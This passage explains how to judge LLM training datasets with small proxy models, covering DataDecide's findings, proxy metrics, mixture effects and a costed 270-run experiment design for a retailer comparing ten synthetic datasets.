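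Rankings from models with 150 million parameters correctly showed which of two data collections was better for the billion-parameter model in about 80% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. The smaller models used about 2% of the compute, because they had 15% of the parameters and trained on 15% of the tokens. The 25 collections form 300 pairs, so about 60 decisions were wrong. Many of the mistakes were probably between collections of similar quality, where a wrong choice makes little difference. Even for the billion-parameter models, the standard deviation of scores between seeds could be two points.

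The accuracy of the predictions depended on the test. Small models gave useful predictions for ARC Easy, a set of simple science questions, with about a hundred-thousandth of the compute. HellaSwag needed far more, and BoolQ was hardly predictable. For small models, measuring the probability given to the right answer often worked better than counting right answers. With this measure, 0.01% of the compute was enough to predict more than 80% of the decisions on several benchmarks, including two programming tests on which small models solve almost nothing. Magnusson and colleagues also tried eight ways of extrapolating from several sizes, and none beat ranking the collections at one size.

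*Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) uses the same 25 collections, and models of only 4 to 90 million parameters, to look for measurements that can rank datasets without benchmark questions. It warns that loss on general text is a poor guide to benchmark performance. The learning-rate remedy's highest reported correlations are for loss, so this warning applies to them, although the remedy also improved benchmark predictions.

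Wang and colleagues object that *DataDecide* used the same training settings for every collection at a given size, so the collections it ranked best may be best only under those settings. Neither project tested models larger than a billion parameters. Mohri and colleagues found that unfiltered text eventually overtook filtered text as models and training runs grew, a reversal that small experiments can miss.

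### Data that behaves differently in a mixture

The other data used in training can change a dataset's value too. If 2,000 refund answers raise the retailer's student from 40% to 78%, a second set of 2,000 similar answers might add only one point, even though it would look as good as the first if tested alone. Other data can also make a dataset more useful. For example, worked solutions might help only after the student has learned the vocabulary from other data.

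The best mixture can also change with model size. Wang and colleagues cite a 2025 proof by Gu and colleagues that the best ratio of factual text to ordinary web text can shift significantly between small and larger models. A developer therefore can't always find the right proportions on a small model and reuse them for a large one.

### A test with 270 training runs

Suppose the retailer wants to compare ten synthetic datasets. A test that takes these findings into account would use three students, three learning rates and three seeds:

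10 datasets × 3 students × 3 learning rates × 3 seeds = 270 training runs

1. Choose students that differ in family, size and earlier training, and include the model that the retailer expects to use. The others could be a small Llama base model and a larger model already trained to reason.
2. Use the same number of tokens, the same number of passes and the same batch size for every dataset. Make one of the ten datasets a random selection from the pool, as a control.
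3. Train at a third of the usual learning rate, at the usual rate and at three times that rate. If the highest or lowest works best, try another beyond it.
4. For each dataset and student, average the three seeds and choose the learning rate with the best score on a set of validation questions.
5. Compare the chosen models on separate test questions, with each student's score before training as the baseline. Also test skills that the data was not meant to change, with more than one wording of the prompt.

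If every dataset were as large as the retailer's 42,000 refund answers, training students with one, three and eight billion parameters would cost about $2, $6 and $16 a run at the prices assumed earlier. Ninety runs for each student would cost about $2,160 in total. Testing the resulting 270 models on 1,000 questions each, with answers of 1,500 tokens, would generate 405 million tokens and add about $80 at an assumed $0.20 per million.

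The retailer could do a third fewer runs by trying each learning rate with one seed (90 runs) and then training with three new seeds at the best rate (another 90). It should leave the first seed out of the final average, because the chosen rate may have scored best with that seed by luck.

To see whether value is a property of the data, the retailer can fit a formula like the one Patel and Han used for recipes and datasets:

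gain = average + student effect + dataset effect + remainder

If the remainder is no larger than the noise between seeds, the datasets rank in much the same order for all three students. A large remainder means the best dataset depends on the student. For example, dataset A might raise the three students' scores by 12, 9 and 6 points, and dataset B by 8, 7 and 9. A has the higher average, but a retailer that plans to use the third student should choose B. If all ten datasets were equally good, the same one would come first for all three students only about once in 100 tests, so a consistent winner would be fairly strong evidence that the datasets differ in quality.

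Three student models can't represent every model, and next year's base model may already have learned what the winning dataset teaches. The test covers each dataset alone, and testing all 45 pairs the same way would take another 1,215 runs. The test also can't detect a hidden trait that none of its questions reveals.

It also cannot explain why one student benefits more than another. Qwen and Llama differ in both their pretraining data and details of their design. To separate the effects of the two, researchers would have to pretrain the same architecture on different data, and different architectures on the same data, then fine-tune each model on the ten datasets.
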